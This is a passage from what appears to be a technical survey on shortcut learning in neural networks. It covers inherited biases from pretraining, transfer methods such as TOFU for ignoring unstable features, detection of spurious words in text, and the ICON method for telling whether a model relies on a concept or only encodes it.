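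A classifier built on PubMedCLIP detected COVID-19 with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But on images from one of the two data sources, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-free cases. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's inherited reliance on text. The target task's training data could also explain it, because every positive image came from that source, compared with only 168 of the 2,720 negative images. Even a network with no pretraining could have learned to treat the source as a sign of disease.

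Their test on trucks distinguishes better between the explanations. They trained classifiers for eight kinds of truck on top of different pretrained networks, then added a logo to every test picture.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with a logo |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Trained with class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |
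| CLIP without its most text-sensitive features | 85.2% | 85.0% |

The truck pictures were the same for all the networks, so the drop for CLIP must come from the pretrained network. Words in a picture often help CLIP match the picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognize when two crops come from the same picture, and they had a different weakness. On a task with 16 kinds of fish, their similarities depended on the people holding the fish. When the test used only pictures with people, rebalanced across classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. It fell by less than 3 points for CLIP and the network trained with labels.

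#### Traces of the camera

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Every digital picture carries faint traces of the camera and of later processing, such as JPEG compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue that networks learn to detect these traces because they correlate with what the pictures show. For example, in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken with longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

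To test the explanation, the researchers randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They compressed a chosen share of each class's pictures with its assigned setting and the rest with random settings. As this share grew, a linear probe could more easily identify the JPEG setting from the trained network's activations, and the setting interfered more with object recognition. Probes also became better at identifying traces that the researchers had not manipulated, such as resizing and camera make. The networks had apparently learned to pick up low-level traces in general.

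A similar test with real camera data used three sets of 6.4 million LAION pictures, in which the link between camera settings and topics was weak, natural or strong. Stronger links again led to more interference.

The interference was modest for a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues classified each test picture by its most similar training pictures. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the case where the test picture had the same JPEG setting as the correct class and the case where it had the same setting as all the wrong classes. Blurring, removing colour and varying colours during training reduced the difference to 1.4 points, and adding a layer trained to hide the JPEG setting reduced it further to 0.3. Together, these measures lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.2% to 76.5%.

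These tests show that pretraining can make a model rely on camera traces, but they don't measure what happens to that reliance during fine-tuning. Stojnić and colleagues leave open how strongly it affects later tasks. That reliance could matter when a hospital replaces its scanners, for example, if the old and new machines leave different traces.

#### Bias before and after adaptation

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) measured social biases in 29 CLIP models, such as differences in accuracy by gender or skin tone. They then adapted the models to answer questions about pictures or write captions, and measured the biases again. Across 28 comparisons covering different measures, tasks and attributes, they found no consistent link between bias before and after adaptation. The adaptation connected each CLIP model to a frozen language model, and the adapted representations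 became similar whichever CLIP model they started from.

This result is reassuring about one common form of adaptation, but finding no correlation is weak evidence against inheritance when the measurements are unstable. In the same study, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias across a whole dataset had the highest gender bias on pictures of guitars.

### Fixing a language model before fine-tuning

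If reliance on a shortcut carries over from one task to another, a repair might too. One organisation could then fix a pretrained model once, and everyone who fine-tunes it would benefit. Two studies of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether repairs carry over.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that a repair can carry over when a model is fine-tuned again. One of their tasks was hate-speech detection, where classifiers often wrongly flag harmless sentences that mention a group, such as "I am a Muslim". They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one hate-speech dataset, with a penalty on the importance of words from a list of group names. For each listed word in a text, the penalty adds the square of the change in the prediction when that word is removed. They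 then discarded the last layer and fine-tuned the rest of the model on a second dataset, this time without the penalty.

The table gives the total difference between the false-alarm rate for each group's sentences and the overall rate, measured on artificial test sentences. Lower values are better. One dataset came from the social network Gab and the other from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

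| Source and target | No source task | Source task without penalty | Source task with penalty | Penalty on the target task itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab, other half of Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The repair clearly survived when both halves came from the same dataset. Between datasets, much of the improvement came from the additional training task, and the extra gain from the penalty was smaller than the variation between runs. Applying the penalty to the target task worked best in every row. Freezing the repaired layers to preserve the repair usually made the results worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen network has less capacity to learn the new task properly, so it relies on simple cues. Repairing several biases at once was also unreliable.

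Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found little benefit from a different repair. They estimated and subtracted the directions in RoBERTa's word embeddings that encode a bias, then fine-tuned the model to predict people's occupations from short biographies. The repair reduced the bias they measured before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon from a biography with "he" as from one with "she". Differences in the fine-tuning data explained most of the remaining bias. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa from random weights instead of pretrained ones, it showed nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations.

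These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Jin and colleagues trained the whole network to ignore certain words while doing a similar task. Steed and colleagues removed a direction from the embeddings without using any task, and the model could easily relearn what was removed when fine-tuned on biased data. They consider their results broadly consistent with the earlier ones, since both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what came before it.

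Their second task, detecting toxic comments, also provides good evidence of inheritance. False alarms were common for comments that mentioned terms such as "gay". When they removed every comment with these terms from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model's bias across terms hardly changed (its correlation with the original pattern was 0.93). For a model without pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.09. The linear argument predicts this result, because the embedding of a word that never appears in the target data receives no gradient, so the model keeps whatever it learned about that word in pretraining. Deleting all mentions of a sensitive word can therefore preserve the association that the deletion was meant to remove.

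*BiasFlow* (2026) reports a similar result for images. A network was trained to recognize blond hair, with gender as the shortcut, then frozen and given a new last layer to recognize smiles. Regularizing the source network against the shortcut, combined with group DRO, raised worst-group accuracy on smiles from 74.0% to 79.6%. But results across methods were mixed, and the paper doesn't claim a general benefit. Gender may be partly useful for recognizing smiles, so removing information about it can also do harm.

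#### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Users of newer language models often prompt them with instructions or a few examples instead of fine-tuning them. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested Llama, Falcon and Mistral models on sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations. They measured how much more often a model chose each occupation for "he" than for "she", first from its raw word probabilities and then from its answers to a prompt. Across 40 occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

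Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so it would be surprising if the pattern disappeared. The correlation also describes the pattern of the bias and gives little information about its size. For the smaller Llama model, average bias on sentences with only one correct reading fell from 27.7% to 7.3% with a prompt, even though the same occupations remained the most affected. Sivakumar and colleagues tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, and none worked consistently across models and tasks.

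### What favours carry-over and what prevents it

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested when pretraining still makes a difference if all layers can change during fine-tuning. They pretrained one network to recognize gender and three others to recognize hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 CelebA pictures for 11 other attributes and measured the gap between false positive rates for women and men. The network pretrained on gender had a larger gap than all three others for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. For the other seven attributes, at least one of the other networks had a gap at least as large.

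The target pictures had gender correlations of their own, so this experiment measures how much bias pretraining adds. Pretraining added more when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the target data, and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute. More data reduced the effect. The gender network needed about 512 pictures to become no more biased than its comparison network for earrings, and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Changing the target data also helped. In one case, moving the paper's measure of the correlation from 20% to 30% nearly halved the bias without reducing performance.

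Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze layers. That can't be the whole explanation, since gender still affected age predictions after all layers were retrained on 10,000 balanced faces. But in that experiment, the source and target tasks were both age prediction. The pretrained features were directly useful for the new task, so fine-tuning may have done little to replace them.

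| Condition | Favours carry-over | Works against it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers trained | Last layer only | All layers | Salman and colleagues, yellow square |
| Shortcut in the target pictures or texts | Absent | Present and unrelated to the label | Salman and colleagues, yellow square; Steed and colleagues, removed terms |
| Correlation in the target data | Strong, in the same direction | Weak or reversed | Wang and Russakovsky |
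| Core feature | Harder to learn than the shortcut | Easier to learn | Wang and Russakovsky |
| Number of target examples | Hundreds | Thousands | Wang and Russakovsky |
| Repair before fine-tuning | None, or only to word embeddings | Training on a similar task with a penalty | Jin and colleagues; Steed and colleagues |

None of the conditions in the third column is a guarantee, as the balanced faces show. The second is also hard to meet for a shortcut nobody suspects, because collecting balanced examples requires knowing about the shortcut. A partial substitute is to fine-tune several differently pretrained networks on the same target data and compare their mistakes, as in the test with trucks and logos. If only one network fails on a group of pictures, its pretraining is the likely cause. If they all fail, either the target data contain the shortcut or the networks inherited the same one.

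## Learning on one task what to ignore on another

When two tasks share a shortcut, there is good reason not to copy the source model, but the source data can still be useful. If the source task has several environments, comparing them can reveal which feature is unstable, and the target classifier can then learn to ignore it. Bao and colleagues call their version of this idea TOFU, for "transfer of unstable features". It needs at least two source environments, but only inputs and labels from the target task.

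Suppose the cow and camel pictures come from two countries, and nobody recorded where the sheep and antelope pictures came from. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. This is true of 90% of the animals in the first country and 80% in the second.

### From mistakes to groups

TOFU has three steps on the source task and two on the target task:

1. Train one classifier on the first country's pictures and another on the second country's.
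2. Apply each classifier to the other country's pictures. Within each species, separate the pictures it gets right from those it gets wrong. The first country's classifier leans on the background, so most of the cows it gets wrong in the second country stand on sand.
3. Train a network f to turn pictures into points, so that batches of one species with the same outcome (right or wrong) lie close together and batches with different outcomes lie far apart. The easiest way to do this is to record the background.
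4. Apply f to the sheep and antelope, and divide each species into two clusters. Ideally, these are sheep on grass, sheep on sand, antelope on grass and antelope on sand.
5. Train the target classifier to minimize the loss on the worst of the four clusters, as in group DRO.

Nobody has to label a background at any point.

The second step relies on a theorem. Take pictures of one species from one country. Draw two large batches that the other country's classifier got right and one batch that it got wrong. If Z̄ is the average value of the unstable feature in a batch, then

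‖Z̄(right₁) − Z̄(right₂)‖ < ‖Z̄(right₁) − Z̄(wrong)‖.

If the classifier is right more often about cows on grass than about cows on sand, grass must be more common among the cows it gets right than among the cows it gets wrong. As the batches grow, the averages of the two "right" batches approach the same value, and the average of the "wrong" batch approaches a different one.

Suppose an animal's outline matches its species in 75% of the pictures in both countries, because the other animals are distant or half hidden. In the first country, a cow-like outline makes "cow" three times as likely as "camel", and grass makes it nine times as likely. If outline and background are unrelated within a species, these odds multiply. The odds that a cow-like animal is a cow are then 27 to 1 on grass and 3 to 9 on sand. The table applies these odds to 1,000 cows from the second country and, like the proof,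 treats the classifier as if it predicted "cow" with exactly the estimated probability.

| Outline | Background | Cows | Probability of "cow" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow-like | Grass | 600 | 96% | 579 | 21 |
| Cow-like | Sand | 150 | 25% | 38 | 112 |
| Camel-like | Grass | 200 | 75% | 150 | 50 |
| Camel-like | Sand | 50 | 4% | 2 | 48 |

Of the cows that the classifier gets right, 95% stand on grass, compared with 31% of those it gets wrong. The outline looks like a cow's in 80% of the first group and 58% of the second. By the theorem, the two groups must differ in the unstable feature, but they can also differ in the core feature, so f may encode some of the outline as well.

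Real classifiers also pick the more probable species instead of choosing at random. In this example, such a classifier would always follow the background, and the split would be perfect. But if outlines matched the species 95% of the time, it would always follow the outline. Grass would then be equally common among the right and wrong cows, and f would learn to record the outline. EIIL has a similar weakness when the ERM network has learned the core feature. A trained network is less clear-cut than either case, so the theorem doesn't show how well the method works in practice.

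The third step uses a *triplet loss*, which compares two batches that should be close with one that should be far away:

max(0, δ + d_same² − d_different²).

d_same is the distance between the average outputs of f for two "right" batches, and d_different is the distance between those for a "right" and a "wrong" batch. Bao and colleagues set the margin, δ, to 0.3. If f gives 1 for grass and 0 for sand, the averages for the cows above are 0.95 and 0.31. Their squared difference, 0.41, exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero. If f instead recorded the time of day, which is unrelated to the mistakes, all the averages would be equal and the loss would be 0.3.

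Each comparison must use images of only one species. Correctly classified cows are mostly on grass and correctly classified camels are mostly on sand, so pooling them would train f to represent grass and sand as similar. When Bao and colleagues ignored the labels in this step, mean accuracy over eight transfers fell from 74.7% to 52.7%.

### How well it worked

The main tests covered 12 transfers within four datasets. The first contained coloured digits, with odd and even digits as the two tasks. The second contained beer reviews, rated separately for look, aroma and palate, to which the researchers added an artificial word that usually matched the rating. The third, ASK2ME, contained abstracts about cancer genetics, and the shortcut was whether an abstract concerned breast cancer. The fourth, Waterbirds, was divided into a seabird task and a waterfowl task. In the test data, the shortcut's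 correlation with the label was reversed for digits and beer and absent for the other two.

The three transfer baselines began with an unbiased model of the source task, learned from its environments. One froze the model's features and trained a new last layer, another fine-tuned the whole network, and the third trained on both tasks together. The "oracle" is group DRO with the true shortcut labels.

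| Dataset | Transfers | ERM | Frozen features | Fine-tuning | Joint training | TOFU | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 2 | 11.0% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| Beer reviews | 6 | 55.4% | 28.7% | 55.8% | 56.8% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| ASK2ME | 2 | 75.5% | 67.9% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 80.7% | 81.6% |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 78.5% | 91.2% | 80.1% | 90.8% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
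| Mean of all transfers | 12 | 55.2% | 43.7% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 79.3% | 79.6% |

Coming within 0.3 points of a method that uses knowledge of the shortcut is impressive, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible because both tasks in each pair came from the same dataset and had the same shortcut.

TOFU also had an advantage in choosing its training settings. It clustered the validation data with f and picked the settings with the best results on the worst cluster. The baselines picked theirs by average accuracy on validation data with the same bias as the training data. Bao and colleagues use this difference to explain why transferring from look to aroma gave about 75% accuracy, while training directly on two aroma environments gave only 68%. Part of TOFU's lead may therefore come from better settings, and the same clusters could have been used to choose the baselines' settings.

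The blond-hair comparison on CelebA discussed earlier was a less artificial test. TOFU's source task was to recognize eyeglasses, with young and older faces as the two environments. Averaged over the same 38 attributes, worst-group accuracy was 84.9% for TOFU, 66.8% for the best baseline (a fine-tuned source model), and 61.0% for ERM. TOFU also had the best average-group accuracy, at 91.7%.

The clusters separated men from women only weakly. Their shares of men differed by 14 percentage points, compared with 2 for EIIL's environments. Some of the worst-performing groups seem to have been very small. For the attribute "chubby", ERM and TOFU both scored 57.14%, which matches four correct answers out of seven. The mean over 38 attributes is therefore more reliable than the result for any single one.

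### Why an unbiased source model is not enough

On the coloured digits, the source models were about 71% accurate even when the colours were reversed, which is close to the maximum possible with the deliberately wrong labels. But with their features frozen and a new last layer, they were only 14.4% and 19.2% accurate on the target tasks.

A model makes unbiased predictions if its last layer ignores the shortcut, even if the earlier layers still encode it. Suppose the earlier layers output two numbers for each picture, one for the outline and one for the background, each +1 or −1. The last layer for cows and camels has weights (1, 0), so its predictions depend only on the outline. Someone then trains a new last layer on sheep and antelope, where the outline matches the label 75% of the time and the background 95%. Minimizing the average loss gives weights of about 1.1 and 2.9, so the background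 now decides the prediction whenever the two conflict. Fine-tuning the earlier layers too doesn't solve the problem, because using the background still lowers the target loss.

*BiasFlow* recently tested this on CelebA, with gender as a shortcut for blond hair. A network trained with group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. When its earlier layers were frozen and a new last layer was trained on the biased data, this fell to 40.7%, about the same as for an ERM network in the same test (40.0%). A separate probe predicted gender from the group DRO network's activations with 92.5% accuracy.

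During source training, the paper's remedy is to penalise the distance between the average activations of men and women with the same hair colour. This raised the score with a new last layer to 64.1%, a clear improvement. However, the method requires gender labels, and the probe could still predict gender with 72.2% accuracy.

Frozen features worked fairly well on Waterbirds. Bao and colleagues suggest that basic visual patterns such as edges are useful for many image tasks, whereas the words that describe a beer's look differ from those that describe its taste. A text model with frozen features may therefore lack the features it needs for the new task while still encoding the artificial word.

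### When the premises fail

#### The tasks share only part of the shortcut

TOFU can't help if the source and target tasks share no shortcuts. Bao and colleagues argue that tasks often do share them, citing gender bias across many language tasks and geographical bias across several image collections. But a user who doesn't know the target's shortcut can't easily check whether a particular source shares it.

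In one experiment, each source task overlapped only partly with the target. The target had three digits and three colours, while each source task had two digits and two of the colours. ERM reached 26.8% and the oracle 72.7%. TOFU scored between 49.8% and 57.8% with one source task, about 53% with any two, and 72.3% with all three. Two source tasks weren't enough because a network can place blue and green far from red without separating blue from green.

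#### The source environments are too similar

If 90% of the animals stood on their usual background in both countries, 98% of the cows the classifier got right would be on grass, compared with 50% of those it got wrong. Cow-like outlines would appear in 80% of the first group and 50% of the second. The difference in background is smaller than before and the difference in outline is larger, so f is less likely to record only the background. Environments have to differ in how strongly the shortcut predicts the label, not just in appearance.

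This also explains why simpler ways of using environments can fail. Several CelebA baselines learned features with a similar distribution in young and older faces. Such features can still encode gender if both environments have the same share of men. But the link between gender and blond hair may change with age, for example because hair turns white, and TOFU can detect that change from the classifiers' mistakes.

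#### The feature is a legitimate cue

Bao and colleagues assume that the unstable feature has no causal link with the target label. A nature reserve might want to count two species of lark that look almost alike, one living in meadows and the other on dunes. In the training pictures and all future ones, 95% of the birds are in their usual habitat. Plumage alone identifies 70% of them on either background.

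A classifier that identifies birds by habitat is right 95% of the time. If the reserve uses TOFU with cows and camels as the source task, f divides each species into birds on grass and birds on sand. The habitat rule scores 0% on birds outside their species' usual habitat, so training on the worst cluster favours plumage, and accuracy in use drops from 95% to 70%. Validation does not reveal this drop, because accuracy on the worst cluster rises from 0% to 70%.

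An alternative is to keep the unstable feature and learn what it indicates in each new place. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), a classifier that uses only stable features predicts provisional labels, and the model uses these to learn how the unstable feature relates to the true label there. The paper proves that this works without true labels from the new place if the stable and unstable features are independent given the label. For the larks, a classifier based on plumage would assign 68% of the birds in the meadow to the meadow species, which is enough to show that habitat is informative.

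### A source set for separate visual factors

A related dataset can also teach a network to separate visual properties, so that a person can choose which to use. Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors*, generated simple pictures of 50 shapes in 12 colours, with varying texture, lightness and background. Every combination was equally common, so no property helped to predict another.

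The target tasks were at the opposite extreme. In one, each of five kinds of fruit had a single colour during training, and the model then had to name both the fruit and the colour in new combinations. The training data didn't determine which label referred to the shape and which to the colour.

The network produces a separate list of numbers for each property and, on the source pictures, has to predict each property from its own list alone. For the target task, the researchers specified by hand that the kind of fruit depends on the shape list and the fruit's colour on the colour list. The most successful version also prevented the biased target data from changing the lists, so those data trained only the final classifiers.

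The table shows how often the model got both labels right. "Seen" combinations occurred in training and "unseen" ones did not.

| Target task | Without source set, seen | Without source set, unseen | With source set, seen | With source set, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal silhouettes | 95.2% | 0.8% | 56.3% | 32.6% |
| Recoloured fruit | 100% | 2.9% | 95.5% | 40.7% |
| Simple 3D shapes | 100% | 2.2% | 89.5% | 19.6% |
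| Clothes | 92.7% | 1.8% | 32.7% | 17.0% |

The improvement on fruit is large and has little downside. On clothes, which look least like the source pictures, accuracy on seen combinations fell sharply, and a rival method without the source set did slightly better on unseen ones (20.5%). Shape and colour were also not fully separated. On the animal pictures, a linear classifier could still predict the shape from the colour list 46% of the time, down from 77% when the target data could change the lists.

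When each object appeared in at least two colours during training, the network could learn for itself which list to use. On fruit, it chose the shape list in some runs and the texture list in others. Shape and texture both predict the kind of fruit in that dataset, so nothing in the data favoured shape. Someone who knows that texture will be unreliable still has to specify this.

### A related diagnosis without the shortcut

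Another option is a source task where the shortcut is useless, as in the earlier pulmonary edema example. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) wanted to diagnose heart failure from X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They selected training data in which an attribute such as being over 63 matched the diagnosis perfectly, and a test set of 111 patients in which the two were unrelated.

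They first trained their network on two large public collections of X-rays. They then trained it to diagnose pneumonia, using data in which the attribute and the diagnosis were uncorrelated. Finally, they froze every layer except the last, which they trained on the biased heart-failure data. Both diagnoses depend partly on signs such as fluid in the lungs. The table gives the AUROC for heart failure.

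| Attribute that matched the diagnosis in training | No X-ray pretraining, all layers trained | X-ray pretraining, all layers trained | X-ray pretraining, last layer trained | Pneumonia task added, last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

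The full procedure clearly beat training without other X-rays, but how much the pneumonia task contributed is less clear. Pretraining and freezing account for most of the gain, and the 95% confidence intervals for the last two columns overlap widely (0.67 to 0.87 and 0.73 to 0.92 for age).

The final model still used the attributes. Its heart-failure score predicted a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.92 without X-ray pretraining.

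This seems inconsistent with the failure of frozen features on coloured digits. The results probably differ because colour predicted the label in the source data for the digits, so training encouraged the network to encode it, while the pneumonia data provided no such encouragement. Jabbour and colleagues tested this condition with an artificial shortcut, the strength of a blurring filter. The procedure still worked when the filter was slightly correlated with pneumonia. When the correlation was nearly perfect and the filter was easy to detect, the procedure performed little better than training all layers directly on the biased data.

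### Transferring a judgement about words

In text, the shortcut is often a single word. A sentiment classifier may treat "Spielberg" as praise because many of the director's films have good reviews. The word is of little use in reviews of e-readers, but a method for recognizing such words in film reviews might also work there.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a classifier to judge words instead of sentences. For each sentence containing a word, they removed the word and looked for the most similar context among sentences without it. They then averaged the difference between the labels:

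τ = average of (y_original − y_match),

where y is 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one. If similar sentences without "refreshing" are often negative, τ is high and the word probably matters. If replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name leaves the label positive, τ is near zero. Good matches don't always exist, so the word classifier also used the similarity of the matches and other measures. It learned from 100 to 300 words per dataset that people had labelled as genuine or spurious.

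The table gives its AUROC when it learned from words in the same dataset and when it learned from the other dataset for the same task.

| Words labelled in | Film reviews | Kindle reviews | Toxic comments | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.823 | 0.686 |
| The other dataset | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

Judging which words were spurious worked moderately well, and about as well on the new dataset as on the original. Unlike TOFU, this approach doesn't require the two datasets to share a shortcut, only that spurious words behave similarly in both. When Wang and Culotta removed the words most likely to be spurious, AUROC rose by up to 0.2 on film reviews and 0.3 on Kindle reviews for sentences where such words were misleading. It fell by about 0.2 for sentences where the words had been helpful, and because these were more common, overall performance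 declined. Whether removing the words is worthwhile depends on how common misleading sentences will be in use.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, compare datasets directly, without labelled words. They rank words by how much attention a classifier based on the language model BERT gives them, then look for words that rank high in one dataset and low in another. For example, "Spielberg" matters in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews, while "great" matters in both.

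But "delicious" also matters only for restaurants, and it is a valid sign of a positive review. A third step therefore replaces each suspicious word with synonyms. If this changes the classifier's accuracy but barely changes the meaning, the word is probably a shortcut. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

Human annotators checked the top 50 words after each step. For film reviews, the share of real shortcuts was 2% after ranking by attention, 4% after comparing datasets and 32% after testing synonyms. For restaurant reviews, it was 18%, 30% and 56%. The comparison was a weak filter by itself on these two datasets, and most of the increase came from testing synonyms. For kitchen products, where brand names dominated the list, the share was 78% after ranking by attention, and the comparison alone raised it to 100%.

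Masking the confirmed shortcuts during training helped only a little on other datasets. The largest gain was from 71.5% to 72.8%, for a classifier trained on kitchen reviews and tested on film reviews. For a classifier that distinguished surgeons from other physicians, masking reduced the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 to 0.9 percentage points, but mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%.

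A pretrained language model can serve as the second dataset. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) compares each word's nearest neighbours in the model's embedding space before and after fine-tuning. A neutral word that has moved close to words of praise may be a shortcut. The paper uses a training penalty to discourage such moves.

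### Later approaches

More recent methods mostly do without a second task with environments. Li and colleagues' 2025 clustering method uses no related task and outperformed seven other methods, which did not include TOFU, on its four benchmarks. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) uses a broader category for each label, such as "bird" for both waterbirds and landbirds. It needs no group labels in training and covers cases where some combinations of label and shortcut first appear when the model is in use.

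The idea closest to TOFU's is to transfer a way of learning instead of a feature. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read a series of labelled image embeddings and classify a new one without changing its weights. When they trained it on Waterbirds in the obvious way, it memorized the task, and its worst-group accuracy was the same with 512 labelled examples as with two.

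Shuffling the order of the numbers in the embeddings for each series made memorizing useless. Keeping the shortcut in the labelled examples but removing it from the images to be classified forced the network to learn not to rely on it. With both changes, the network matched and sometimes beat ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, but it failed on new tasks with shortcuts.

Training on many artificial tasks with different shortcuts solved this for new tasks generated in a similar way. Success on tasks that might come from a different process depended on how severe the shortcut was. Harutyunyan and colleagues found the learned procedure more brittle than conventional training under severe shifts. Training the procedure also required shortcut labels, so people still had to identify the shortcuts in the training tasks.

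## Telling whether a model relies on a shortcut or only encodes it

Before trying to remove a shortcut such as grass from a trained model, someone should check that the model *relies* on it, meaning that changing the grass changes the model's predictions. If a borrowed concept detector can recover grass from the model's activations, the model *encodes* grass, but it may not use it to make predictions.

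### Why a successful probe proves little

Later layers can largely ignore a shortcut that earlier layers still encode, as in the group DRO network in *BiasFlow*. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which erasing a property from a network's activations often left the predictions unchanged, even though a probe had found the property easily.

A probe can even succeed when the network ignores the concept. Suppose a network has a single activation, which is 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, whatever the background. In the audit data (the labelled examples used for the check), 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A probe that predicts "grass" when the activation is 1 and "sand" when it is −1 is 90% accurate. On audit data with balanced backgrounds, its accuracy would be 50% for the same network. Statisticians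 call this omitted-variable bias, because the probe leaves out the species, which explains the activation better.

Two concepts can also be correlated. If a brain-scan model relies on sex, income and body mass index may score highly too, only because they differ between men and women.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) comes closer to measuring reliance, because it measures how the model's output responds to a small step along a concept's vector. But the vector may not isolate the concept. Rane and colleagues cite a test on CelebA, where beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The vectors for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction, and adding the "necktie" vector in an image generator also added facial hair. A model that responds to this vector might rely on neckties, beards or neither.

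### Dividing a layer's variance among the concepts

ICON, short for Independent Canonical Concepts, considers all the concepts together. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome (the label the model predicts). It works as follows:

1. Label the audit examples for every concept and the outcome. Record the activations at one layer, and rescale every variable to the same mean and variance.
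2. Use partial least squares, a statistical method for correlated variables, to find a weighted sum of the concepts and outcome and a weighted sum of the activations that vary together as much as possible. Subtract this pair from the data and look for the next one. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
3. For each pair, calculate how much of the layer's variance its weighted sum of activations carries, and how much of that the concepts and outcome explain. Everything else goes into an unexplained share.
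4. Divide the explained part among the original variables. Sort them by their squared weights in the pair, then add them to a regression one at a time. Each variable gets credit only for the variance it adds to what the earlier ones explained.

Adding up the credit over all the pairs gives each variable's importance, and

sum of all importances + unexplained share = 1.

The last step matters because correlated variables share variance, and we can't determine from the data alone which variable to attribute it to. In the example with one activation, species and grass have a correlation of 0.8, and the correct answer is to attribute everything to species. The table compares ICON's rule with three standard alternatives.

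| Rule for assigning the variance | Species | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Consider each variable alone (marginal R²) | 100% | 64% |
| Count only what a variable adds to all the others (partial R²) | 36% | 0% |
| Average over both orders (Shapley R²) | 68% | 32% |
| Add the variable with the larger weight first (ICON) | 100% | 0% |

The same rule can hide a real shortcut. Suppose the activation is instead 0.6 × species + 0.4 × grass, with each coded as 1 or −1. The network relies substantially on grass, but species has the larger weight, so ICON assigns species nearly all the shared variance and gives grass only 6%. With balanced backgrounds in the audit data, grass would get 31%. An audit set is therefore much more informative when the suspected shortcut is only weakly correlated with the label.

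#### Tests with a known answer

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images, where they could set each concept and measure its true effect on a layer. Only 15 of the 100 concepts affected the images, and they trained 90 networks. The error is 0 when a method distributes importance perfectly and 1 when it gives all the importance to the wrong concepts. At the penultimate layer, ICON's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for partial R², the best of seven alternatives. At the layer before, the errors were 0.34 and 0.52.

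Most of ICON's advantage came from rejecting irrelevant concepts. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes gave the irrelevant ones 8 to 12 times as much importance, while ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much. ICON's error also leveled off with about 250 labelled images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it at the penultimate layer. The comparison is slightly unfair to probes and CAVs because their scores, unlike ICON's, aren't meant to be shares of variance.

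Even a perfect division of a hidden layer's variance shows only what the layer encodes, not whether the model relies on it. In the simulated networks, concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the label accounted for 32 to 46% of the true importance at the penultimate layer, but only 1 to 2% at the output. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through several layers. The output is the best place to check for reliance, and partial R² had a slightly lower error there than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). ICON is mainly useful for showing where in the network a concept disappears.

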